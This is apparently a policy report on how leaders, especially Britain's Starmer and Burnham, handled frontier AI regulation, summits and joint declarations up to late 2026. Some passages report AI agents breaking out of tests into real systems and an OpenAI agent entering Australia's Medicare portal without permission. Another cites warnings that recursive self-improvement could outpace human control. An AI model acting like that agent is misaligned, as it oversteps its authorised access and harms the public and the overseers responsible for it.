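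An audit published in late January 2026 found that his government had delivered 75 per cent of the plan's proposals, which The Spectator Australia (2026) called "a level of success rare in Whitehall". A former adviser told the magazine that AI was one of the few things going well in the government, but that ministers risked squandering it. The audit counted completed actions, so it cannot show whether the plan raised growth.

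On 8 July 2026, twelve days before Starmer left office, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that the growth zones had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He said this had taken almost no public money because the government's main contribution was faster planning and permits. He also said that he had negotiated for 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, and that most of the government's effort had gone into getting people and businesses to use AI.

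Starmer also pursued American investment directly. He and Trump signed a technology agreement during the president's state visit in September 2025, when American companies promised to spend £31 billion in Britain.

Critics thought the government had become too close to the industry. According to an article in Just Security, Kyle's complaints about "blockers" of growth echoed those of American technology billionaires, and Starmer's launch speech was perhaps the most disappointing part of the event. But Starmer did not neglect safety altogether. The Spectator Australia credits him with putting substantial resources into AISI when he could have let it shrink.

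The action plan shows that Starmer's government could move quickly on AI when he wanted it to. It is an imperfect comparison with the missing law, because ministers could carry out most of the plan without Parliament's approval, and few companies would object to measures such as cheaper electricity.

### The reasons for the delay

Ministers and their allies offered several explanations for the missing bill, and each accounts for only part of the delay.

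Starmer's main aim was growth, and he needed technology companies to invest. The manifesto had promised rules for only a handful of AI developers, so the law would not have affected a hospital using AI to read scans or a firm building a data centre in Wales. But it would have covered some of the companies whose investment ministers were seeking.

Relations with Trump cannot explain the first omission, since he did not return to office until January 2025, six months after the King's Speech. The government also sometimes clashed with American technology companies. In his October 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said he was proud of having stood up to "the richest man in the world", of banning non-consensual AI-made intimate images, and of announcing a social media ban for children under 16. Ministers were evidently willing to annoy these companies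 over harms that voters could already see, whereas rules for frontier AI would have protected people mainly from harms that had not yet happened.

Britain's dependence on the United States became a more serious constraint. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee on business, told Narayan at the July hearing that the United States had delayed British access to certain advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan replied that Britain could not build everything itself and should try to gain bargaining power by becoming indispensable in some areas, such as the design of some chips. He thought this would give Britain much more leverage in five years' time, which would be too late to help a prime minister who wanted a law in 2026.

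Copyright was a separate dispute that ministers attached to the safety bill. In December 2024 the government had proposed letting AI developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owners objected. Musicians, writers and publishers fought the proposal, and the Lords repeatedly voted to make developers disclose what they had used. Ministers got their data bill through in June 2025 by promising to return to the subject. The dispute was still unsettled a year later, when a speaker in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 complained that the issue "continues to be kicked down the road" while AI companies took artists' work without consent or payment (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Kyle had decided to put copyright and safety in one bill, which the manifesto had not required, so rules for a few AI developers had to wait for a settlement between the whole AI industry and the creative industries.

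Narayan later used copyright as an argument against having a safety law. At Labour's conference in autumn 2026, he claimed that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the necessary data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that John Buyers, a lawyer specialising in AI, thought the minister was overstating the position. Training on unlicensed work usually exposes a developer to a civil claim from the owner, but it is not banned. Breese also describes a case against the developer Stability AI in which Getty Images, a photograph agency, had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Copyright law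 therefore does little to restrain a company that trains a model in California and sells it to British customers.

Lack of time is the weakest of these explanations. Parliament can pass only so many bills a year, but the prime minister has the most say over which ones go first. Labour had a majority of more than 170 seats in the Commons in 2024, and the government found time for data protection, online safety and cyber security. It could have found time to regulate AI companies if Starmer had wanted it to.

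### Burnham's first four months

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 with a programme centred on domestic reform. Cavanaugh and Singer wrote that week that he would have to balance domestic priorities against a harsher international environment. His advisers had doubts about Starmer's approach to AI, and Byrne, citing the Financial Times, told the July hearing that they were acutely concerned about relying on an American model of "unfettered tech boosterism". Their concern was about who profited from AI and where power lay, and it did not commit Burnham to a law on dangerous models.

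Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for the promised bill, and moved science and innovation to an enlarged business department. He also promoted Narayan to the cabinet, which Narayan presented as proof that the prime minister took AI seriously. However, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Burnham had said he needed to be persuaded to give AI its own cabinet minister.

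Some people who had followed the issue closely wanted Burnham to revive the manifesto promise. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argued that the case for a law had changed since 2024. Labour's original proposal was based on what AI might one day do. Since then, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software, and the chancellor had told banks to prepare for a major security event. Ritchie thought keeping the promise would be good policy and would also help Burnham politically.

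In September the voluntary system began to look less reliable. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that neither company would give AISI access to test its new models. Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month, though it had given AISI early access to Mythos only months earlier. No British law required the companies to submit anything.

Politicians were also hearing warnings from inside the AI industry. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would threaten the human species within ten years. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked in the Commons about the withheld model, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In September Burnham said that such warnings had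 made him think again.

Burnham's first response to his new concern about AI was a diplomatic plan. Britain was due to chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He told Labour's conference that he would use the presidency to put AI "centre stage" and develop a global code that captured its benefits while recognising its risks.

His ministers were less clear about what they would do at home. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories during the Industrial Revolution, but that these achieved little until the government appointed inspectors in 1833. He concluded that Britain needed expert institutions as well as laws. He said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but announced no legislation. Unlike the factory inspectors, AISI has no statute to enforce. Khan reports that a few weeks before the end of November,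 the government was still refusing to commit to either an AI bill or an AI regulator.

### Parliament asks for a law

Two parliamentary committees had meanwhile concluded that Britain needed new legislation. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, drawn from both Houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report called for a new AI law and an oversight body with real powers and a remit covering the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

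The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Byrne, examined frontier AI more closely. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs first heard on 13 October from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. They then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned AISI and senior officials.

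The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. Seven of the committee's eleven members were Labour MPs, so the report was partly a message from the governing party to its own leader. The committee praised AISI's work as invaluable but identified three things that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee: access to a model before its release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment. It recommended targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, legal rights for people whom AI affects, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. It thought none of these would be enough alone.

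The committee also argued that regulation could promote growth, because businesses and the public would not adopt AI widely unless they trusted it. It cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion of output each year, making the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Starmer's government had treated safety rules as something that might slow growth, but the committee thought that not having them might slow it more. The estimates do not show how much of the gain depends on regulation.

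### The letter and the four principles

On 29 November AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham. De Zoete had previously advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street. They made the letter public the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this appeared to be speeding up development. AI might eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement, they wrote, a process called recursive self-improvement.

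The two directors thought that, if nothing changed, AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise and control it, though they called themselves "highly uncertain". *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes two further points from the letter: there was no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would work on much more capable systems, and governments might get clear evidence of a sharp acceleration only after it had begun. A bill can take a year to pass, so a government that waits for such evidence may not have time to legislate.

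The following day, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other Commons committees and question the prime minister several times a year. According to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Byrne asked him how Britain would defend itself against AI-enabled attacks and against systems that were developing faster than anyone could make them safe. Burnham read out two passages from the letter and called his appearance "the start of a new conversation about AI". He said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also confirmed that attackers had probably used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits.

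He then proposed four principles for international agreement. Most correspond to gaps Byrne's committee had identified in British law twelve days earlier.

| Burnham's principle | What it would require | What the committee found missing in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene | Adequate controls on training, containment and use inside companies; a power to halt deployment |
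| Transparency | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | Mandatory incident reporting; adequate protection for whistleblowers |
| Independent verification | Outside experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps working inside their laboratories | A legal right of access to models; independent checks on safety claims |
| AI for good | Developers maximise the benefits and keep powerful models from people who would misuse them | Adequate safeguards before a company releases a model that it cannot recall |

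Byrne welcomed the principles and asked whether the companies would accept them. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought governments needed to intervene. He said even they were worried about the lack of "guardrails", a word he borrowed from Trump.

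Burnham had become personally involved. Two days before the hearing he had spoken to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also announced a new cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. It said AISI would offer its expertise to other countries and publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham hoped G20 leaders would agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency.

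The only legislation in the announcement was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is not an AI bill. It would make operators of essential services, data centres and IT firms protect themselves better and report serious attacks within 24 hours. Those duties fall on the organisations that attackers might target. Burnham only "asked" AI developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations. Khan objected on 1 December that "principles are not laws", and by 5 December the government had not announced a law on frontier AI or a new regulator.

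Burnham had clear reasons to begin with the G20. He had a summit to prepare for, a cyberattack to respond to and an institute that other governments respected. Calling for an international agreement also let him lead on AI without first confronting AI companies or the US government over a British law. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) doubted, based on Burnham's first four months in office, that he would keep to his own timetable for securing safeguards before the Manchester summit in November 2027.

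### Could a keener prime minister have passed the law?

The strongest evidence that Starmer's neglect mattered comes from his first six months. He had a clear manifesto promise, a huge majority and a technology secretary who wanted to legislate. Trump had not yet returned to office, and ministers had not yet tied the bill to copyright. A prime minister who cared about the promise as much as Starmer cared about the action plan could have put a short bill in the first King's Speech, perhaps one that only required developers to give AISI access to new models and to report dangerous incidents. Leaving the bill to a minister who could not get it prioritised alone was enough for the promise to fail.

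A short bill would still have required difficult decisions about which models to cover, what officials could do with a company's secrets, and whether AISI or another body would enforce the rules. Kyle never published a draft, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this his officials had settled. They may have had good reasons for needing more time, but two years is a long time to go without publishing a draft.

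From 2025 onwards the obstacles were greater. Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and Byrne's committee accepts that they are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament can still set conditions for selling their products in Britain, as it does for foreign cars and medicines. The European Union and South Korea have both passed binding AI laws that reach foreign companies, so a country can legislate without having a leading AI developer of its own. But if British rules were strict, a company might release its models there late or not at all. British businesses would then lose access to useful tools, and AISI might lose some of the cooperation that has let it examine models early. This risk looked like a good argument for a voluntary system while companies were giving AISI their models, but it became less persuasive once they started to withhold them anyway.

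Rules about sales would also miss much of what AISI described in its letter. If a company in California uses an unreleased model to build its successor, the dangerous stage may come before anyone in Britain can buy the product. Controlling that would require action by the American government or an agreement it supported. Burnham's decision to start with the G20 therefore has some merit, even though it also lets him avoid domestic legislation. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot force members to keep their word, so the United States or China could reject the compact, or sign it without changing anything.

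Burnham's record so far suggests that a prime minister's concern about AI is not enough to produce a law quickly. But he has been in office for less than five months, and his government refused to commit to a bill only a few weeks ago. He has said that independent experts must be able to check developers' work and that developers must report incidents. Without waiting for the United States or China, Parliament could give AISI a legal right to carry out those checks in Britain and require any company selling there to report incidents. A short bill covering both could pass well before the Manchester summit, and if none did, Burnham would find it hard to blame a lack of time.

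## Summits and joint statements by leaders since Bletchley

Other leaders have already tried the method behind Burnham's plan for a G20 compact. After Sunak's summit at Bletchley in November 2023, governments met to discuss AI in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. Each host chose the agenda, so the summits are a fair guide to how much one leader can change when other governments also have to agree to a joint statement.

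Governments signed declarations and companies made voluntary commitments at these meetings, but no meeting produced a treaty. Any effect therefore has to show up in what governments and companies did afterwards.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, co-chaired the Seoul summit with Sunak. Leaders met by video on 21 May 2024 and ministers met in person the next day. Yoon wanted his country to be seen as a leading AI power, and he widened the agenda from safety alone to include innovation and inclusivity.

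Most of what was agreed at Seoul still concerned safety. Ten governments and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration and agreed to connect their testing institutes in a network. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* describes a second text, which ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed. They agreed to identify thresholds at which the risks from a model would be unacceptable without safeguards. One of their examples was a model that could help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign.

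The ministers meant to develop these thresholds in time for the next summit, in France, but Emmanuel Macron had other priorities. He feared that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, and France was home to Mistral AI, Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models. He named the event the AI Action Summit, invited the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to co-chair it, and used it to attract investment. On the eve of the meeting he announced €109 billion of mostly private money for AI projects in France. He told companies to "plug, baby, plug" into the country's nuclear electricity. Safety became one of several topics, alongside jobs, energy use and open access to the technology.

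About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement. It mentions safety in a single line, in a list with openness, inclusion, transparency and ethics, and contains no thresholds. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the joint statement. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the delegates that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned against heavy regulation. The British government gave almost the opposite reason, saying that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Some commentators suspected Starmer of following the United States, which his office denied.

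Modi's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first of the series in a developing country. He wanted to show that India was an AI power and to focus the summit on how AI could benefit poorer countries. "Safe and trusted AI" was the theme of one of seven working groups. Indian ministers reported about $250 billion in investment pledges for infrastructure. Companies made new voluntary commitments on sharing data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages. Both are useful but have little to do with catastrophic risk.

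More governments signed in New Delhi than at any earlier summit. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations supported the final declaration, and this time they included the United States, Britain and China. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He could sign anyway because the declaration created no obligations and no institution with authority.

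| Summit | Host's main aim | What governments signed | Major refusals | How much concerned safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | To add innovation and inclusion to Bletchley's agenda | A leaders' declaration (10 countries and the EU) and a ministerial statement (27 and the EU) | China | Most of it, including a plan for shared risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment in France and Europe | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI (about 60 countries) | United States, Britain | A small part |
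| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI for development, and India's standing | A declaration on AI's impact (86 countries and two organisations) | None of the main AI powers | One theme of seven |

The hosts clearly changed the agenda, since the texts match their stated aims. It is less clear whether they changed what governments would agree to. Biden's government signed in Seoul, but nine months later in Paris, Trump's government refused to sign a much milder text. A French president who cared only about catastrophic risk would have faced the same American delegation and would probably have got fewer signatures. Macron could still have asked for the thresholds, which would at least have shown publicly who objected.

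### What became of the companies' Seoul promises

The most specific result of the Seoul summit was a set of company pledges called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China and two developers from the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later, including the chipmaker Nvidia. The pledges had a deadline, unlike the commitments the White House obtained from American companies in 2023.

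Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the summit in France, explaining how it would look for severe risks in its models and what it would do if it found them. The framework was supposed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and describe how the company would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the thresholds, the company promised not to develop or deploy it. The companies also promised to assign clear internal responsibility for safety and to be somewhat open about their methods.

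These promises went further than anything companies had accepted at Bletchley, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed one.

About half of the twenty companies had published something when the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 all did so that day or in the week before, which suggests that the deadline prompted them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and tracks these documents, counted twelve companies with a published framework in March 2025 and still twelve in its December 2025 review. The companies without one included Mistral AI, which is based in France, the summit's host country.

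Some of the twelve had complied only loosely. xAI published a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline and published it in August. Anthropic and OpenAI had released their first frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the summit could have prompted only the later ones.

Publication also reveals little about quality. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates how companies manage risk, gave no developer more than 35 per cent in July 2025. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises, because Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available in March and published the safety information only weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. The promises were voluntary and nobody had defined when a model counts as released, so nobody could settle the dispute.

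Companies have kept the Seoul promise to stop least well. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures beforehand. It argued that stopping alone would achieve little while others carried on. That may be true, but the Seoul promise was meant to apply in that situation.

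Since 2025 some of the Seoul commitments have become law. California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models expects one too. A company that publishes a framework today may be obeying a statute rather than keeping a promise to Yoon and Sunak, so the number of frameworks published since then would be a poor measure of whether the commitments worked. The laws do show that legislators found the idea usable. They might have taken it from the companies' own earlier policies, but Seoul had made it an industry norm with signatories on three continents.

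### Fumio Kishida's Hiroshima process

The G7's work on AI is older and less glamorous than the summits that began at Bletchley, but it has been steadier. Japan chaired the group in 2023, and in May its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, started the Hiroshima AI Process at the G7 summit in Hiroshima, the city he represents in parliament. Officials from the seven countries and the EU then negotiated guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The leaders published both on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit.

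Under the code's eleven points, developers should test their models for risks before and after release, allow independent outside testing, report capabilities and limits publicly, share information about incidents, protect their models from theft and help people recognise AI-made content. A common code suited Kishida because the EU was about to pass a binding law, while Japan and the United States preferred voluntary rules. It would let companies work across all three without Japan copying the EU's law, and it gave him a diplomatic success in his home city.

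In May 2024 Kishida went to Paris to launch a "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions that supported the process. By then Italy had taken over the G7 chair, and its officials worked with the OECD to turn the code into a questionnaire for companies. Kishida resigned as prime minister on 1 October 2024. The OECD opened the reporting scheme in February 2025 and published the first twenty reports that April. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms took part, but Meta and xAI did not.

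The G7's AI reporting scheme is a durable commitment by the definition used here, though a modest one. It outlasted Kishida's time in office because the OECD hosted it permanently and a second government was willing to complete it. It requires little of companies, since they describe their own practices, the OECD does not check the answers, and a company that files nothing faces no penalty. Any Japanese prime minister would have put AI on the G7's agenda in the spring after ChatGPT's release, but Kishida also began a process with a next step, when a single paragraph in the final communiqué would have been easier.

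The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code are similar, but the Seoul commitments are more demanding because companies promised to stop if a model was too dangerous. No institution was responsible for following up on that promise, whereas the OECD regularly sends out a questionnaire about the Hiroshima code.

### The statement of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of tests and into real computer systems, and safety returned to the agenda of leaders who had shown little interest in it. Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre began calling colleagues abroad in September after Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger warned publicly about the pace of development. Støre argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products.

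Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb then led a joint appeal, released as the UN General Assembly gathered in New York. Stubb's office posted the text on 21 September as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The Dutch government published it the next day, and by then the number of countries had risen to 21, according to Stanciuc (2026).

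The signatories made three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
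3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call governments together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

In the first demand, the leaders asked companies to adopt mandatory testing, but only a government can make testing mandatory. Most of the signatories were running governments, yet none of them promised in the text to pass such a law. The third demand refers to thresholds that nobody has agreed on, although ministers in Seoul had set out to define them more than two years earlier.

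The launch list included Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, Pedro Sánchez of Spain, Anthony Albanese of Australia, Lawrence Wong of Singapore, Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, William Ruto of Kenya and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers. The group includes countries that seldom appear together in technology policy, but few of the signatories represent a country where companies build frontier models.

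Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. South Korea was not on the launch list either. The initial signatories therefore included none of the leaders of the four countries that had hosted AI summits, nor the leader of Japan, where the Hiroshima process began. Burnham's absence was especially awkward because he was promoting his own G20 plan that week.

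Trump answered the appeal within a day in his speech to the General Assembly, where he "totally" rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as AAP News' *'Wait and see'* reports. Albanese, who was in the audience, told reporters afterwards that humans had to stay in control and that he would wait to see the outcome of Trump's meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. He had already called the two countries "the big two giants" in an interview quoted in Business Standard's *Australian PM Albanese urges world to act for humanity in AI race* (2026), while insisting that middle powers had an important role. His reply to Trump conceded that this role is limited when the two countries do not cooperate.

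Wong argued for going ahead anyway. According to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026), he wrote that AI's risks cross borders and that governments had to keep finding practical ways to "build common ground and bring more countries along". A leader who had not signed made the next attempt to do so.

### Macron's second text

On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about fifty leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a surprising document from the host of the 2025 summit. The signatories name loss of control and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) among the risks they want to manage. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models they control, even during training and internal use. Governments promise whistleblowers confidential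 channels and protection from retaliation.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six governments, those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it was too weak.

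The wording supports CeSIA's view. Developers will back independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company can continue as before. The signatories also list earlier work they are building on, including the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments. That is some evidence that the older texts are still useful, if only as a starting point for new ones.

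Macron was president for both Paris meetings, but the February 2025 summit was about investment, while the November 2026 meeting produced a declaration about losing control of AI. At the United Nations that September, he had argued that governments should act at once and avoid repeating the mistakes they had made with social networks. He may have changed his mind, but the more obvious difference is that by November 2026 AI agents had broken into real systems and the heads of leading companies were asking for help. Macron's personal priorities seem to have shaped the first meeting more than the second.

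### Albanese and the Australian test

If a joint statement matters, its signatories should act on it at home. Australia is the best test case because its prime minister signed one in September and announced binding rules in November.

Albanese had not always favoured such rules. In December 2025 his government published a national AI plan that shelved earlier proposals for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and relied on existing laws. In July 2026 he announced a new national framework. *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan* (SBS News, 2026) described it as covering copyright, education, the workforce and energy. *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) reported that it included an Office of AI and a set of national standards. The framework was not mainly concerned with dangerous frontier models.

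By then, an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without permission. The breach, on 18 June, would change the debate, but the government did not yet know about it. OpenAI told the government in September and apologised for both the breach and its slow response. Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the incident was "completely unacceptable". He also said that its direct effects were minor, but that a similar breach elsewhere might be more serious.

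Albanese's government ordered a rapid review. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported on 25 September that new AI laws might start in 2027 and require companies to report security breaches. On 10 November, the day after the Paris Call, Albanese announced a safety regulator and legislated standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists the main duties companies would have: to let independent experts evaluate their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and notify the government of incidents quickly. The regulator could impose significant penalties, but ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026) noted that ministers had not yet set their size.

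These duties resemble the first two demands of the September statement, with a regulator added to enforce them. Reportable incidents would include "misaligned behavior" by a model as well as ordinary security breaches. The industry department's existing AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

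The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is that agencies consider a new offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Current law may not cover the Medicare breach. Albanese did not directly respond when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

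| Australian measure | What it would do | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National AI standards | Set rules on safety, copyright and data centres | Announced in July, with mandatory safety duties added to the plan in November |
| AI safety regulator | Enforce the duties and penalise companies | Planned |
| Independent evaluation | Give outside testers access to frontier models | Proposed, with the existing institute as tester |
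| Incident reporting | Make companies tell the government quickly | Proposed |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | Make companies criminally liable for some harm by their models | Under consideration |
| The review's 18 recommendations | Improve the response to incidents and consider changes to the law | Accepted, and begun according to the government |

None of the new duties had become law by late November. On 20 November, EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) still described the regulator as planned. Labour's unkept promise in Britain is a reason not to assume the duties will become law. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough qualified people to test models and investigate incidents, and a new law alone would not provide them.

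The September signature probably explains little of this. Albanese was prime minister both when his government shelved mandatory guardrails and when it revived them. In between, an American company's agent breached an Australian government system, and the government presented the regulator as a response to that breach. Australia, whose government had the firmest plans for a law, is also absent from the November lists for the Paris Call.

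Albanese's role is still relevant, because a different prime minister might have accepted OpenAI's apology or stopped at tighter security for government websites. Burnham has so far responded to the attack on Britain's benefits department with principles and a diplomatic plan. The cases differ because outside attackers were probably using AI tools in Britain, while OpenAI's own agent was responsible in Australia, which made a law aimed at developers the natural response there. But the comparison suggests that leaders still choose how to respond to an incident, even when the incident is the reason they have to choose.

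Norway has done less at home, although its prime minister helped to start the appeal. Urke (2026) reported in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that the government was working on a new AI safety strategy in October, while researchers warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. On 12 November Norway and Britain published the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers computing capacity, defence, AI security and international governance. A government can take both steps without passing a law.

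### Do summits help or get in the way?

Supporters of summits can point to institutions and research that would be hard to explain without them. The international scientific report begun at Bletchley gives governments a common description of the risks, and its second full edition came out in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. Governments agreed in Seoul to form a network of testing institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including Kenya and Singapore. Its members have since jointly tested models in several languages and on tasks that models perform as agents. Officials who have compared methods can exchange results more easily after an incident, and governments without their own experts can learn from those that have them.

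The network has also survived changes of leader. Sunak lost office within two months of the Seoul summit, and South Korea's constitutional court removed Yoon in April 2025 over his declaration of martial law. The institutes' researchers and officials did not need a president's attention to keep working together, and they continued under the new name of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The signatories of the Paris Call gave the network a role in making test results comparable.

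However, shared knowledge depends on governments wanting it, and the United States, the most important AI power, can leave this kind of cooperation as easily as it joined. It supported the first edition of the scientific report but declined to support the second, as the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed.

Critics argue that summits also do harm, because they let leaders look active without confronting AI companies. Within a few days, a declaration gives a prime minister a photograph, headlines and a reputation for taking the danger seriously. A law takes longer, makes enemies in industry and usually earns its author less attention. A leader who can get credit for a declaration therefore has less reason to attempt a law. Companies benefit too, since they can answer demands for regulation by pointing to promises they have already made.

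Britain under Sunak and Burnham fits this account, but the pattern does not hold elsewhere. The European Union gave final approval to its AI Act on the day leaders met for the Seoul summit, and South Korea's parliament passed an AI law seven months after the country hosted it. Australia signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, then shelved its guardrails, then promised new ones. The countries most active in summits did not legislate least, as we would expect if summits generally took the place of laws.

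A more defensible complaint is that leaders have kept signing texts whose main parts depend on laws that do not exist. The Seoul ministers needed thresholds, and the signatories of the September statement needed somebody to make testing mandatory. The Paris Call promises "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, but when Burnham's government signed it in November 2026, Britain had no statutory safety standards for frontier models.

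## Joe Biden's executive order and its revocation

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a US president can influence them without waiting for other governments to agree. In July 2023, Joe Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, and on 30 October he signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies a long list of instructions. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Little else changed that day, so the change of president probably caused what followed.

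### Biden's own part

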